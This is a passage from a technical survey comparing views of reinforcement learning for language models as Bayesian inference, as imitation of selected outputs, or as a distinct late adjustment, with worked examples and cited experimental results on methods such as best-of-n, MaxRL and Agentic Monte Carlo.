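If the target is a posterior, a developer can choose it first and decide separately how to approximate it, for example by training or sampling. One way to sample is to use the imaginary judge as a softer filter, which keeps every right response and keeps a wrong one with probability 0.135. This returns an exact sample from p* after about two draws on average.

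A more common method is best-of-n, in which a program draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. With n = 4, the user sees a wrong answer only if all four are wrong, which happens 13% of the time. A then appears 65% of the time and B 22%. For a reward that is only ever 0 or 1, this is exactly the KL-regularised target for some β, here about 0.43. With finer-grained rewards the match is approximate. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, cite a theoretical result that best-of-n is nearly optimal for the KL-regularised problem. They also give an upper bound on how far it moves from the base model:

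KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 the bound is 0.64, and the true figure in the example is 0.48. Since the bound grows only with the logarithm of n, moving much further from the base model takes a great many samples. (Power sampling, another method without training, sharpens the base model's own probabilities and uses no reward, so its target is different.)

Best-of-n has to finish every response before it can choose. Mudgal and colleagues instead score unfinished responses. They train a network, the prefix scorer, to estimate V, the average reward that the base model would earn if it continued from a given partial response. At each step, the program adjusts the probability of every candidate token z:

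p(z | text so far) ∝ p₀(z | text so far) · exp( V(text so far + z) / β )

They prove that this is the optimum of a token-by-token version of the objective, which isn't quite the same as p*. If one opening leads to the right answer half the time and another never does, then at β = 0.5, p* multiplies the odds of the first opening over the second by the average of exp(r/β), which is 4.19. Controlled decoding multiplies them by exp(average reward/β), which is 2.72. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states the condition for token-level and response-level targets of this kind to agree: the normalising constants along a response must accumulate to the same total for every response.

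Mudgal and colleagues also tried a blockwise variant, which samples K short continuations, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. On a small PaLM 2 model, with response length as the reward, blockwise decoding with K = 6 did about as well as best-of-50. Both methods got more reward for a given KL divergence than PPO or DPO. With a reward for helpful and harmless replies, the token-by-token method improved little on the baselines, the blockwise one helped substantially, and neither matched best-of-n. The prefix scorer may have limited these results, since it picked the reply people preferred only 63% of the time, against 71% for the reward model. The scorer transferred to other, larger base models without retraining.

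### Agentic Monte Carlo

Agents that take many steps, such as shopping on a website, need something more elaborate. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, adapt a method that statisticians use for tracking hidden states over time. The agent's language model stays frozen, and may even be a commercial model that developers can reach only through an interface. The method works as follows:

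1. Run the frozen agent on training tasks and record its attempts.
2. Train a smaller model on these records to predict how much reward the agent will still earn from a given state.
3. On a new task, run N copies of the agent in parallel, each with a weight.
4. After each step, multiply a copy's weight by exp(V(now) − V(before) + r(before)/β), where V is the value estimated from the smaller model. The weight rises if the attempt now looks more promising than it did.
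5. At selected steps, draw N attempts with replacement in proportion to the weights, so that poor attempts tend to disappear and good ones to be duplicated. Then make the weights equal again and continue.

With the exact V, sampling from the final weighted attempts gets closer to sampling from p* as N grows. The exact V is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, but Hwang and colleagues train on the simpler expected reward. In their experiments they ran 15 copies and reported the attempt with the highest reward:

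| Task | Frozen model | One attempt | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Steering beats best-of-15 in every row except the last. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's attempts in that row were already so good, and so alike, that the value model learned too little from them and discarded promising ones. Steering was less reliable when they prompted an untrained model to estimate the values. It sometimes did better than best-of-15 and sometimes worse.

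They also compared the method with GRPO on SciWorld, using Qwen-2.5-3B for both and taking GRPO's score from earlier work. Agentic Monte Carlo scored higher once it ran 25 attempts. This is good evidence that developers can get RL-sized gains from a frozen model, but weaker evidence that the two methods produce the same distribution. Most of the improvement in the table comes from picking the highest-scoring of many attempts, which isn't the same as drawing one sample from p*.

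### Prompts as evidence

Things other than rewards can also update a prior. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) notes that prompting is conditioning by definition, because the user chooses the text that the model continues.

Since this is true by definition, it explains little without a claim about what the model infers from the text. Fan develops such a claim for prompts that contain worked examples, building on earlier theory by Wakayama and Suzuki. On this account, each stretch of text comes from some hidden task, such as "answer key" or "worked solutions", and the examples are evidence about which task it is. Suppose the base model gives bare answer keys a probability of 0.7 and worked solutions 0.3. The prompt then shows one fully worked problem, which has a probability of 0.05 in an answer key and 0.8 in a set of worked solutions.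 By Bayes' rule, worked solutions are now 87% likely, so the model will probably write out its steps for the school question too.

In theory, a predictor that updates this way achieves the lowest possible prediction error, so with enough data and capacity, pretraining should push a model towards updating this way. The theory also implies that the order of the examples shouldn't matter. In practice it can, and Fan treats this as a departure from the ideal. The Bayesian account of prompting is therefore a useful idealisation that real models don't follow exactly.

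*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out a limit on prompts that doesn't apply to rewards. A prompt can condition a model only on something that could be observed in its data, never on a fact about the world. If the user writes "the following solution is correct", the model predicts what tends to follow that sentence, and people have written it above plenty of wrong solutions. A reward program that compares the answer with 1,251 doesn't have this problem. Both methods produce a conditional version of the base model, but only the reward conditions it on success.

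### Chain of thought as a hidden variable

With a chain of thought, the answer also depends on text that the model has written itself. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) treats this reasoning, z, as an unobserved variable between the question x and the answer a. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it:

p(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

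Suppose the model triples one third with probability 0.3, and then writes 1,251 in 95% of cases. With probability 0.1 it divides by two-thirds, and then writes 1,251 in 90% of cases. Otherwise it multiplies by two-thirds and never writes 1,251. The total probability of 1,251 is (0.3 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.375.

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) explains that reasoning before answering can help because p(a | x) may be hard to model directly even when each of the two factors is easy. The sum also differs from the probability that the model assigns to 1,251 when it must answer immediately, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) makes explicit. Asking for reasoning therefore changes which of the model's distributions the answer comes from.

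Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ chains of 100 tokens. But each sampled chain gives one draw from p(a | x), so a program can estimate the distribution by sampling many chains and counting their answers.

If the right answer is known, Bayes' rule also gives the probability that a particular line of reasoning led to it. Given the answer 1,251, the probability that the model tripled one third is 0.285/0.375, or 76%. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) uses this posterior for training, through expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for models with hidden variables. The algorithm alternates between estimating which reasoning probably led to the known answer and training the model to produce such reasoning.

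The hidden-variable update is close to an RL update, despite the different terminology. When the answer is whatever the reasoning ends with, the hidden-variable update, which is the gradient of log p(a | x), equals the average of ∇ log p(z | x) over the chains that reach the right answer. The policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 is that same average multiplied by p(a | x). The two updates therefore point in the same direction for any single question, but they weight questions differently. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, the hidden-variable update is a hundred times larger than the policy gradient.

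*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* adds a correction to reduce noise, which makes its method more like reinforcement learning. As the model becomes more accurate, the correction gives more weight to wrong reasoning when it occurs and less to right reasoning, much as GRPO gives its largest coefficients to rare outcomes.

However, a chain-of-thought prompt alone only samples reasoning from the prior, p(z | x). The samples aren't conditioned on the answer, so they include the chains that end in 556. Training on rewarded reasoning, by contrast, moves the model towards the posterior.

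### The target and the trained model

Even with the same target, two methods can behave differently during training, and they can end with different policies if the network cannot represent p* exactly. The RL objective minimises KL(p ‖ p*), which averages over the policy's own responses. Training on reward-weighted examples minimises the reverse, KL(p* ‖ p), which averages over the target's responses. If a policy never gives response B but otherwise matches the target, KL(p ‖ p*) is 0.23 and KL(p* ‖ p) is infinite. Korbak cites a comparison by Go and colleagues in which the two directions gave different trade-offs between alignment and diversity. Zhang adds a third method, which fits the logarithm of p* by regression. Its gradient matches RL's at the start of a step but not afterwards, and with a restricted network it can converge to a different policy.

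Fan limits the claimed equivalence to targets and the form of the updates, and says that the methods still differ in how they acquire and use their training signals. But Fan describes PPO-style training as approximating the same projection as reward-weighted training, which doesn't fit the identity derived above, where the divergence is taken in the opposite direction. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, a PPO-style update and a GRPO update nearly coincided when the samples covered the target well, and diverged when they didn't. Since both are policy-gradient methods, we can infer little about prompting or imitation from their agreement.

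Real training also stops before the optimum. The results of Mudgal and colleagues show this indirectly. No policy can earn more reward than p* at the same KL divergence, so a PPO policy that earns less than best-of-n at the same divergence cannot have reached its target. In the thesis, Korbak accordingly separates the claim that RLHF conditions the base model on human preferences "in the limit" from the stronger hypothesis that the models developers actually train are best seen as conditional versions of the base model. Hubinger and colleagues take the stronger hypothesis seriously but are unsure whether it holds for RLHF.

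The 2022 paper also states that its theory did not explain the known pattern that reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for p* partly explains this. For a small tilt, the gain in expected reward is about σ√(2 · KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model. In the three-answer example this predicts a gain of 0.43, which is correct to two decimal places. But this relationship holds between the optima for different values of β, and doesn't explain why a single training run at one β should follow the same curve.

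### When developers drop the KL term

RLVR runs without a KL penalty are the hardest for the inference view to explain, because the formula for p* does not cover them. One reply is that stopping a run early could replace the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) varied the penalty in RL runs and judged the results with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for human opinion. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty made the score level off sooner, much like ending the run early, though this finding may be sensitive to training settings. Even if early stopping keeps the policy as close to its starting point as a penalty would, that doesn't show that the resulting policy is p*.

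Another reply is to use a different prior. In Zhang's framework, the reference model is the recent version that generated the samples, so each round of training is a Bayesian update of the previous round's result. The formula still applies, but the updates accumulate. If every round reached its optimum, k rounds with the same reward would equal a single update with β divided by k. Ten rounds at β = 0.5 would leave response C with a probability of about three in a billion. A Bayesian may use a posterior as the next prior when new evidence arrives, but RLVR often reuses the same questions and so counts the same evidence repeatedly.

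The best-supported reply comes from *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that RL stays close to its starting model even without an explicit constraint, because it trains only on responses the model already gives. Lambert similarly explains the effect by saying that the updates stay local to responses the model already finds probable. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL term. Scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while SFT reached similar accuracy on the new tasks only by losing older skills.

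In a small image-classification task that could be run to convergence, the amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the starting model, whichever training method was used (R² = 0.96; in the language models it was 0.71). SFT on labels built to achieve perfect accuracy with the least possible divergence forgot even less than RL did. This supports the inference view on an important point, since the model's final distribution predicted its behaviour better than the training algorithm did.

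They also prove, in a simplified setting, that policy-gradient methods converge to the solution with the smallest KL divergence. This result can't hold for every kind of model, as the three-answer example shows. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per response and is trained with the exact policy gradient, without a penalty and in tiny steps, until it is right 90% of the time. A then has probability 0.80 and B 0.10, a ratio of eight to one. The KL-regularised target with the same accuracy keeps the original ratio of three to one, with probabilities of 0.675 and 0.225. The divergences from the base model are nevertheless similar, at 0.61 for the trained model and 0.55 for the target. A policy can therefore stay close to the base model in KL and still lose much of the balance between right answers that the Bayesian formula would keep.

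## The view that reinforcement learning is imitation of selected outputs

RL starts without the examples that supervised learning needs, but it produces them during training. The model writes responses, and the reward determines which ones are good. On the imitation view, RL is supervised learning on those good responses. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) sets out a general version of this idea. For a language model with right-or-wrong rewards, the correspondence is exact and takes a few lines to derive.

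### The gradient of the success rate

Let s be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly, which is the sum of p(y | x) over all correct responses y. Since ∇log s = ∇s / s, and ∇p = p ∇log p,

∇log s = (1/s) Σ ∇p(y | x) = Σ [p(y | x) / s] · ∇log p(y | x)

with both sums over correct responses only. The term in square brackets is the probability of response y given that the response is correct. So

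∇log s = E[ ∇log p(y | x), given that y is correct ]

The right-hand side is the SFT update on a dataset of the model's own correct responses. In the three-answer example, that dataset would be 75% A, 25% B and no C. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method called MaxRL on this identity.

The ordinary policy gradient is this update multiplied by s, as with the hidden-variable update for chains of thought. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, therefore has the same target as MaxRL on every question but gives more weight to questions that the model already solves often.

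### How much each question counts

When K of N sampled responses to a question are correct, REINFORCE adds up the updates from the correct responses and divides by N, while MaxRL divides by K. This is the same as weighting each correct response by N/K, one over the pass rate, before averaging over all N. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each gets a weight of 4, and if only one is correct, it gets 16. The weights average to 1 across the N responses if at least one is correct, and to 0 if none is. The question's expected weight is therefore the probability of at least one success, 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the probability that a single response is correct.

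Song and colleagues work out the equivalent weight for GRPO, which is √(s/(1 − s)) in the idealised case. The differences are large for questions that are very hard or very easy:

| Method | Weight at 1% success | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 1 | 9.9 |
| MaxRL, 16 samples | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact maximum likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GRPO gives a nearly solved question about a hundred times the weight of a nearly hopeless one. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes these differences in weighting as differences in the quantity each method maximises, which is roughly log s for rejection sampling, s for REINFORCE, and roughly the arcsine of √s for GRPO, where s is the probability of a correct answer.

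Another way to see the relation is to expand the logarithm:

log s = −Σ (1 − s)^k / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Each (1 − s)^k is the probability that k samples all fail, so the gradient of log s is the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. REINFORCE keeps only the pass@1 term. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that ordinary RL, which people use because they cannot differentiate through the sampling of a response, is a first-order approximation of maximum likelihood.

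The MaxRL paper tests this on image classification, where exact maximum likelihood can also be computed as the standard supervised loss. A ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet received a reward of 1 for naming the right class and 0 otherwise. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely tracked ordinary supervised training. REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with many samples, because the untrained network was rarely right. The MaxRL result is about the clearest evidence for the imitation view, since a method trained only on rewards behaved like one trained on the labels. But REINFORCE also imitates correct outputs, so "imitation of the correct outputs" is an incomplete description of an RL algorithm.

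The weights also matter for language models. Song and colleagues compared MaxRL with REINFORCE in six pairs of runs on maths problems. MaxRL had higher coverage in all six, by 1.5 to 4.1 percentage points. REINFORCE had higher accuracy in four, and in all six it did better on science questions that were not part of the RL training. The coverage result is roughly what we would expect from the weights, but they don't obviously explain the science result.

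### One loss from pretraining to RL

If RL is likelihood training on selected responses, it has the same loss as pretraining and SFT, and a developer doesn't have to run the three stages one after another. In what Song and colleagues call unified training, a single program draws examples from a shared buffer that holds web text, demonstrations and the model's own responses. Tokens in web text and demonstrations get a weight of 1, tokens in prompts and wrong responses get 0, and tokens in correct responses get 1 divided by the pass rate. Conventional training is the special case in which the buffer holds one kind of data at a time.

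A controlled test used a model with 124 million weights, trained from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text. The corpus for midtraining, a phase of further text prediction on smaller, more specialised data, was 510 million tokens of worked solutions to puzzles about which floor of a tower each person lives on. The RL questions combined clues in ways the solutions never did, such as "the best friend of the person on the highest floor". Staged training used the general text, then the solutions, then RL. Unified training mixed the solutions into the last fifth of pretraining and again into RL. Both used MaxRL with the same number of RL updates.

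The best of six staged configurations reached 24.5% accuracy and 73.5% coverage (pass@16) on puzzles with eight or nine people, and 16.9% and 64.8% on puzzles with ten or eleven. The best unified configurations were more accurate on both groups, and also on twelve-person puzzles, which neither approach had trained on. Some of that lead may come from selection, because there were 25 unified mixtures to choose from and each score averages only two runs. With total compute held equal, unified training was more accurate on the sizes used in RL only at the smallest and largest budgets, and staged training was more accurate in between. On the twelve-person puzzles, unified training had the best accuracy and coverage at almost every budget.

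The models differed much more in how much they forgot. Before RL, the model trained only on general text had a loss of 2.537 on held-out general text (lower is better), and none of the five unified models exceeded 2.540. The staged model that forgot least had a loss of 4.135, and the one that later did best at the puzzles had 12.36. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would give a loss of 10.8, so this last model predicted general text worse than uniform guessing would, which makes it a rather extreme baseline.

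A larger test used a model with 0.76 billion weights, which Song and colleagues had already put through pretraining and midtraining. They then ran RL on about 12,000 maths problems. Unified runs mixed in text from a 240-million-token general corpus, as a fixed share of the training tokens, and the staged run trained on that corpus before RL. Coverage here is pass@32, and SciQ is a science quiz:

| Model | Maths accuracy | Maths coverage | Coding accuracy | SciQ | Change in corpus loss |
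|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.2% | 57.7% | 16.5% | 51.0% | 0 |
| Staged | 24.2% | 68.6% | 20.6% | 53.0% | +0.047 |
| Unified, 0% mixed in | 24.8% | 68.9% | 20.3% | 50.2% | +0.074 |
| Unified, 2% | 24.0% | 69.6% | 15.4% | 67.0% | −0.127 |
| Unified, 5% | 23.9% | 69.7% | 15.9% | 65.1% | −0.147 |

Mixing barely affected maths scores, raised science scores a lot and lowered coding scores by about five points. The 5% model recovered from the coding drop after a further round of RL on programming problems, scoring 25.0% on the HumanEval+ coding benchmark and 32.7% on MBPP+, compared with 22.9% and 29.8% for the staged model. Song and colleagues also tried replacing the mixed-in text with a KL penalty towards the starting model, but no penalty they tested matched the mixture's combination of maths scores, science scores and corpus loss.

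These results are useful for deciding when to show a model which data, but they don't test whether RL is imitation, because the main staged and unified runs both used MaxRL and so had nearly the same RL loss. Mixing doesn't depend on the theory either, since OpenAI added a pretraining term to the RL loss for InstructGPT in 2022. The shared loss also wasn't always the best way to combine the data. A variant that averaged the RL and midtraining losses separately and added them with a fixed coefficient often scored higher on ten- and eleven-person puzzles, although the best coefficient varied between settings.

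### SFT on curated data as a lower bound

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two from the other side. Suppose some fixed model q wrote the responses and a filter kept the correct ones. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the derivation. The expected reward of the model being trained, p, can be rewritten as an average over q's responses, and the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u then applies to the ratio p/q:

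E over p [ r(y) ] = E over q [ r(y) · p(y)/q(y) ] ≥ E over q [ r(y) · (1 + log p(y) − log q(y)) ]

Training can change only the log p(y) term on the right-hand side. Maximising that side therefore means maximising the average of r(y) log p(y) over q's responses, which is SFT on the correct responses.

In the three-answer example, let q be the base model. At the start p equals q, and the expected reward and its lower bound are both 0.4, so any change that raises the SFT objective must also raise the expected reward above 0.4. Once SFT has fitted its data perfectly, with A at 0.75 and B at 0.25, the expected reward is 1 and the bound is 0.77. If the model always gave A, its expected reward would still be 1, but the bound would be minus infinity because B is in the data and the model would give it zero probability. SFT on filtered responses therefore preserves variety that isn't needed to maximize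 the reward.

The bound gets looser as p moves away from q. To counter this, Qin and Springenberg weight each example by p/q as training proceeds. With the exact, current ratio for a whole response, the update becomes the policy gradient, so this weighting gives a range of methods between SFT and RL. They report 66.7% on AIME 2024 with the weighted method. But in a comparison in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the method raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 11.3% to 17.6%, while its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

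Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that one round of imitation cannot lower the success rate if the model fits its successes exactly. He also shows that, for a single decision, the relative gain equals the variance of the success rate across the possible actions divided by the square of its mean. In the three-answer example this is 0.24 / 0.16 = 1.5, which matches the rise in the success rate from 0.4 to 1.

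The gain from imitating successes is tiny when every action succeeds about equally often. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the policy starts by choosing them equally often. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. A rater with only a slight preference for one answer would create this problem, but a checked maths answer doesn't, because each complete response is either right or wrong. Repetition helps slowly, and here it would take about 110 exact rounds for the policy to choose the better action 90% of the time. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeated rounds approach the best policy under fairly general conditions, but only among actions that the initial policy had some chance of taking.

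### Negative rewards and baselines

One objection is that imitation has no equivalent of a negative reward. A demonstration can make a response more likely, but GRPO and many other RL algorithms also directly make wrong responses less likely.

The objection mostly fails if the samples come from the current model. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards then leaves the expected update unchanged, because the average of ∇log p over a model's own samples is zero. With a baseline of 0.4, the rewards for A, B and C change from 1, 1 and 0 to 0.6, 0.6 and −0.4, but the expected update stays the same. Likewise, a developer who gives wrong answers a reward of −1 can add 1 to every reward and get an imitation problem. The practical version of MaxRL still uses a baseline to reduce noise.

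The equivalence breaks down when the samples come from another model, and negative rewards then do something that imitation cannot. Suppose the samples all come from the base model and the baseline stays at 0.4. The training objective then contains the term −0.24 · log p(C), which grows without limit as C becomes less likely. Training can keep lowering p(C) long after the model has stopped producing C, and in a real network that can damage other outputs. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that dropping the negative examples gives the objective an upper bound, but also keeps the model closer to whatever produced the data, which limits progress until new samples are drawn.

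GRPO's clipping and KL term also may not fit the likelihood form, and Song and colleagues claim the reduction only for "suitable" RL objectives. Rewards between 0 and 1 require an extension of the reduction. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides one by treating every reward threshold as a separate pass mark and averaging the log-probabilities of exceeding each one.

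### Who writes the examples

The loss has the same form wherever the responses come from, but the result can differ considerably. If all the responses are sampled from the fixed base model, SFT on the correct ones keeps the original ratio of A to B. If we instead take a small training step, sample from the updated model, and repeat, each step still imitates the current correct responses, but A becomes more common in the data as it becomes more common in the model. This is why the policy gradient without a penalty drifted away from the original ratio in the earlier example.

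Resampling during training also produces correct examples that could not have been found by filtering the model's initial outputs. Before RL, the staged puzzle model that later did best could solve only 0.37% of the ten- and eleven-person puzzles in 16 tries, so a developer who sampled 16 responses to each puzzle and kept the correct ones would have had almost nothing at that size to imitate. After RL, the model could solve 64.8% in 16 tries. It had also practised on smaller puzzles, some of which it could already solve, and as it improved it began to solve the larger ones. *Agent Q* (2024) described filtered self-imitation as tending to do worse than standard RL, particularly in reasoning. The shortage of correct examples at the start may be part of the reason, though discarding the wrong answers could also have contributed.

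The author doesn't have to be exactly up to date. In the unified maths runs, the model wrote responses and trained on them in parallel, and snapshots from some of these runs found waiting responses that were 12 to 44 updates old. The unified run with no text mixed in was still about as accurate as the staged run, which used fresh samples throughout (24.8% against 24.2%). Each update also took 3.7 seconds instead of 28.8, with 24 processors against 16. So a short delay seems harmless, and what matters is that the author keeps improving. (Whether training on a model's own samples also protects its older skills is a separate question.)

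"Imitation" is therefore an accurate name for the update, but it can make the reward sound less important than it is. If the checker rewarded 556, the same loss would train the model to imitate response C. The imitation view also covers only training. It doesn't explain why a chain-of-thought prompt or a round of self-criticism helps, because neither one fits a distribution to examples.

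## The view that the methods are distinct and reinforcement learning is a late adjustment

A developer who has to choose between a new prompt, a set of example answers and an RL run gets little help from a formula that covers all of them. *Position*, the ICML 2026 paper that wants developers to use RL for adjusting models, starts from roughly this standpoint. It makes five claims:

1. RL is for adjusting a model after pretraining, once the model already shows the desired behaviour some of the time.
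2. If useful examples or other supervision exist, developers should usually train on them before RL.
3. Nobody should assume that RL creates reasoning ability. In current practice it more often refines reasoning that pretraining or SFT has made available.
4. Rewards should be simple and easy to audit, because a strong optimiser exploits the flaws in a complicated one.
5. Self-supervised RL, in which a model improves largely through its own practice, suits structured tasks with checkable progress. It cannot generally replace pretraining or supervision.

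The argument depends mostly on the claim about reasoning, which is that pretraining and examples create a capability and RL adjusts it. *Position* concedes that this claim is about default practice and that RL-first discovery may be possible, but its abstract makes a stronger claim, describing a round of supervision as a prerequisite for reliable RL.

### LeCun's cake

The paper illustrates its view with a comparison that the computer scientist Yann LeCun introduced at a 2016 conference. LeCun said that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. In Lambert's version, pretraining is the bulk of the cake, SFT is the icing and the RL that produces reasoning models is the cherry.

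LeCun was comparing how much information each kind of learning gives the machine. In his slides, LeCun (2017) estimated this at a few bits for some samples in RL, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions of bits per sample in prediction. In the 2019 version, he relabelled the cake "self-supervised learning", a label that suits language models because the text itself contains the right answer for each prediction.

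Worked solutions give a model much more information than rewards do while its successes are rare, which favours putting RL late. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit. If the model answers a question correctly 25% of the time, each reward carries 0.81 bits on average. At 1% it carries 0.08 bits, and at zero it carries nothing. A worked solution that the model would write only once in a million tries carries about 20 bits.

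However, counting bits is a crude way to value a training signal. LeCun warned in his 2017 slides that the bits from prediction are unreliable, and most of the information in a web page has no bearing on whether 1,251 is the right answer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes a related puzzle in RLHF. A reward model can only lose information from the preference data, and sampling from the language model cannot add any, yet this roundabout procedure produces the strongest results.

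### Creating and adjusting

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) makes the distinction more exact by defining a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Including every possible behaviour would make the standard too weak, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. Training elicits a capability when it shifts probability within the accessible support, and creates one when it enlarges that support.

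Elicitation can look dramatic. Suppose that on some hard question the base model gives the right answer once in 1,000 tries and a particular wrong answer 600 times. Under the KL-regularised target, with rewards of 1 and 0, the ratio of right to wrong is

(0.001 / 0.6) · exp(1/β)

Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 changes the right answer from a quarter as likely as the wrong one to 37 times as likely. Benchmark scores would jump suddenly, although the base model could already produce the answer.

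Creation, as Li and Liu describe it, requires a change in how the system produces its attempts. If a solution has 20 steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, a whole attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. A program that can check each step and resample only the wrong ones needs about 40 step-samples. RL can then train the model to produce that solution routinely, but the step-by-step search made it practical to find. Tools and interaction with an environment can also make new solutions reachable by supplying information the model lacked.

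Li and Liu therefore don't think we can tell from the labels SFT and RL which kind of change took place. SFT on a stronger model's solutions may create a capability, whereas SFT on polite phrasing probably just makes an existing habit more regular. This partly supports *Position*, since a reward alone doesn't explain how a capability is created, but it also means that a better score after RL isn't evidence that RL only adjusted existing behavior.

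The main weakness of this distinction is that it depends on the sampling budget. Someone who samples 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of seeing the one-in-1,000 success, while someone who samples 4,000 has a 98% chance, so they could disagree about whether the same training run created anything. Repeated RL also changes what the model samples next. In Song and colleagues' tower-puzzle experiment, the accessible support at 16 tries grew without a separate search procedure.

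### How late is late?

The evidence on timing supports *Position* less than its evidence on ordinary practice does. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to checkpoints saved partway through pretraining, which improved their scores on school word problems. SFT lowered performance on a set of general benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while RL left it essentially unchanged, so doing SFT first has a drawback. However, checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher one afterwards, which is what we'd expect if RL builds on existing abilities.

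The amount of supervision matters too. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* found that the SFT checkpoint with the best score often isn't the best starting point for RL, because by then the model has drifted too far from the base model. A developer who follows *Position* should probably keep the initial supervised stage short.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL without prior supervision to a model with a trillion weights, which is hard to reconcile with calling supervision a "prerequisite". But it also found that a smaller model learned at least as well by imitating the large model's solutions as by prolonged RL. Learning from a good teacher first therefore seems sensible when one exists, though a frontier model may not have one.

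*Ring-Zero* also holds that RL cannot supply mathematical concepts absent from pretraining. This is plausible, but observing what models do after RL can't establish it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work in general, saying that nobody had supplied the missing content and tested whether RL then learned it.

Some researchers reject the idea that RL should come only after next-token pretraining. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining* (Han et al., 2025) proposes an alternative to that pretraining, in which a model learns to reason by RL from scratch on synthetic tasks, with factual knowledge kept in a separate memory.

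### The argument from definition

Another argument for keeping the methods distinct starts from the definition of RL. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) credits Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook with teaching the field for a generation. Sutton and Barto distinguish RL by two features, trial-and-error search and delayed reward. Delayed reward means that an action can affect later situations and the rewards available in them.

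The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What changes | Source of the signal | Uses the model's own attempts? | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain-of-thought prompt | The prompt | The instruction's writer | No | Only while the instruction is present |
| Unaided self-reflection | The prompt | The model's own criticism | Yes | Only while the notes are present |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | The weights | Past choices between answers | Not during training | Yes |
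| RLHF | The weights | A reward model fitted to people's choices | Yes | Yes |
| RLVR | The weights | An automatic check | Yes | Yes |

A fixed chain-of-thought prompt fails this test plainly, because it involves no trials and no reward. Unaided self-reflection has something like a trial, in the first draft, but no reward. DPO on a fixed dataset has feedback without trials. The data show which of two answers people preferred, and the model never finds out how they would judge an answer it has only now begun to favour. (Where DPO's formula comes from is a separate matter.)

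RLHF and RLVR have both trials and rewards, and Lambert describes the core idea of RLVR as almost the textbook definition.

Even RLVR fits the definition only loosely. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) examines the usual set-up, in which each token is an action and the situation is just the text so far. Each action only adds a token to that text, with no response from an outside world. The set-up also spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens. The paper argues that these two assumptions reduce the problem to a single choice per question and make GRPO a form of repeated SFT on filtered samples. Spreading the reward can also favour long answers. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token's share is −0.0058 in a 100-token answer and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. An agent that runs code and reads the error message is closer to the textbook case, because its actions bring back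 information that wasn't already in the text.

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that RL is about understanding your world, whereas large language models are about mimicking people.

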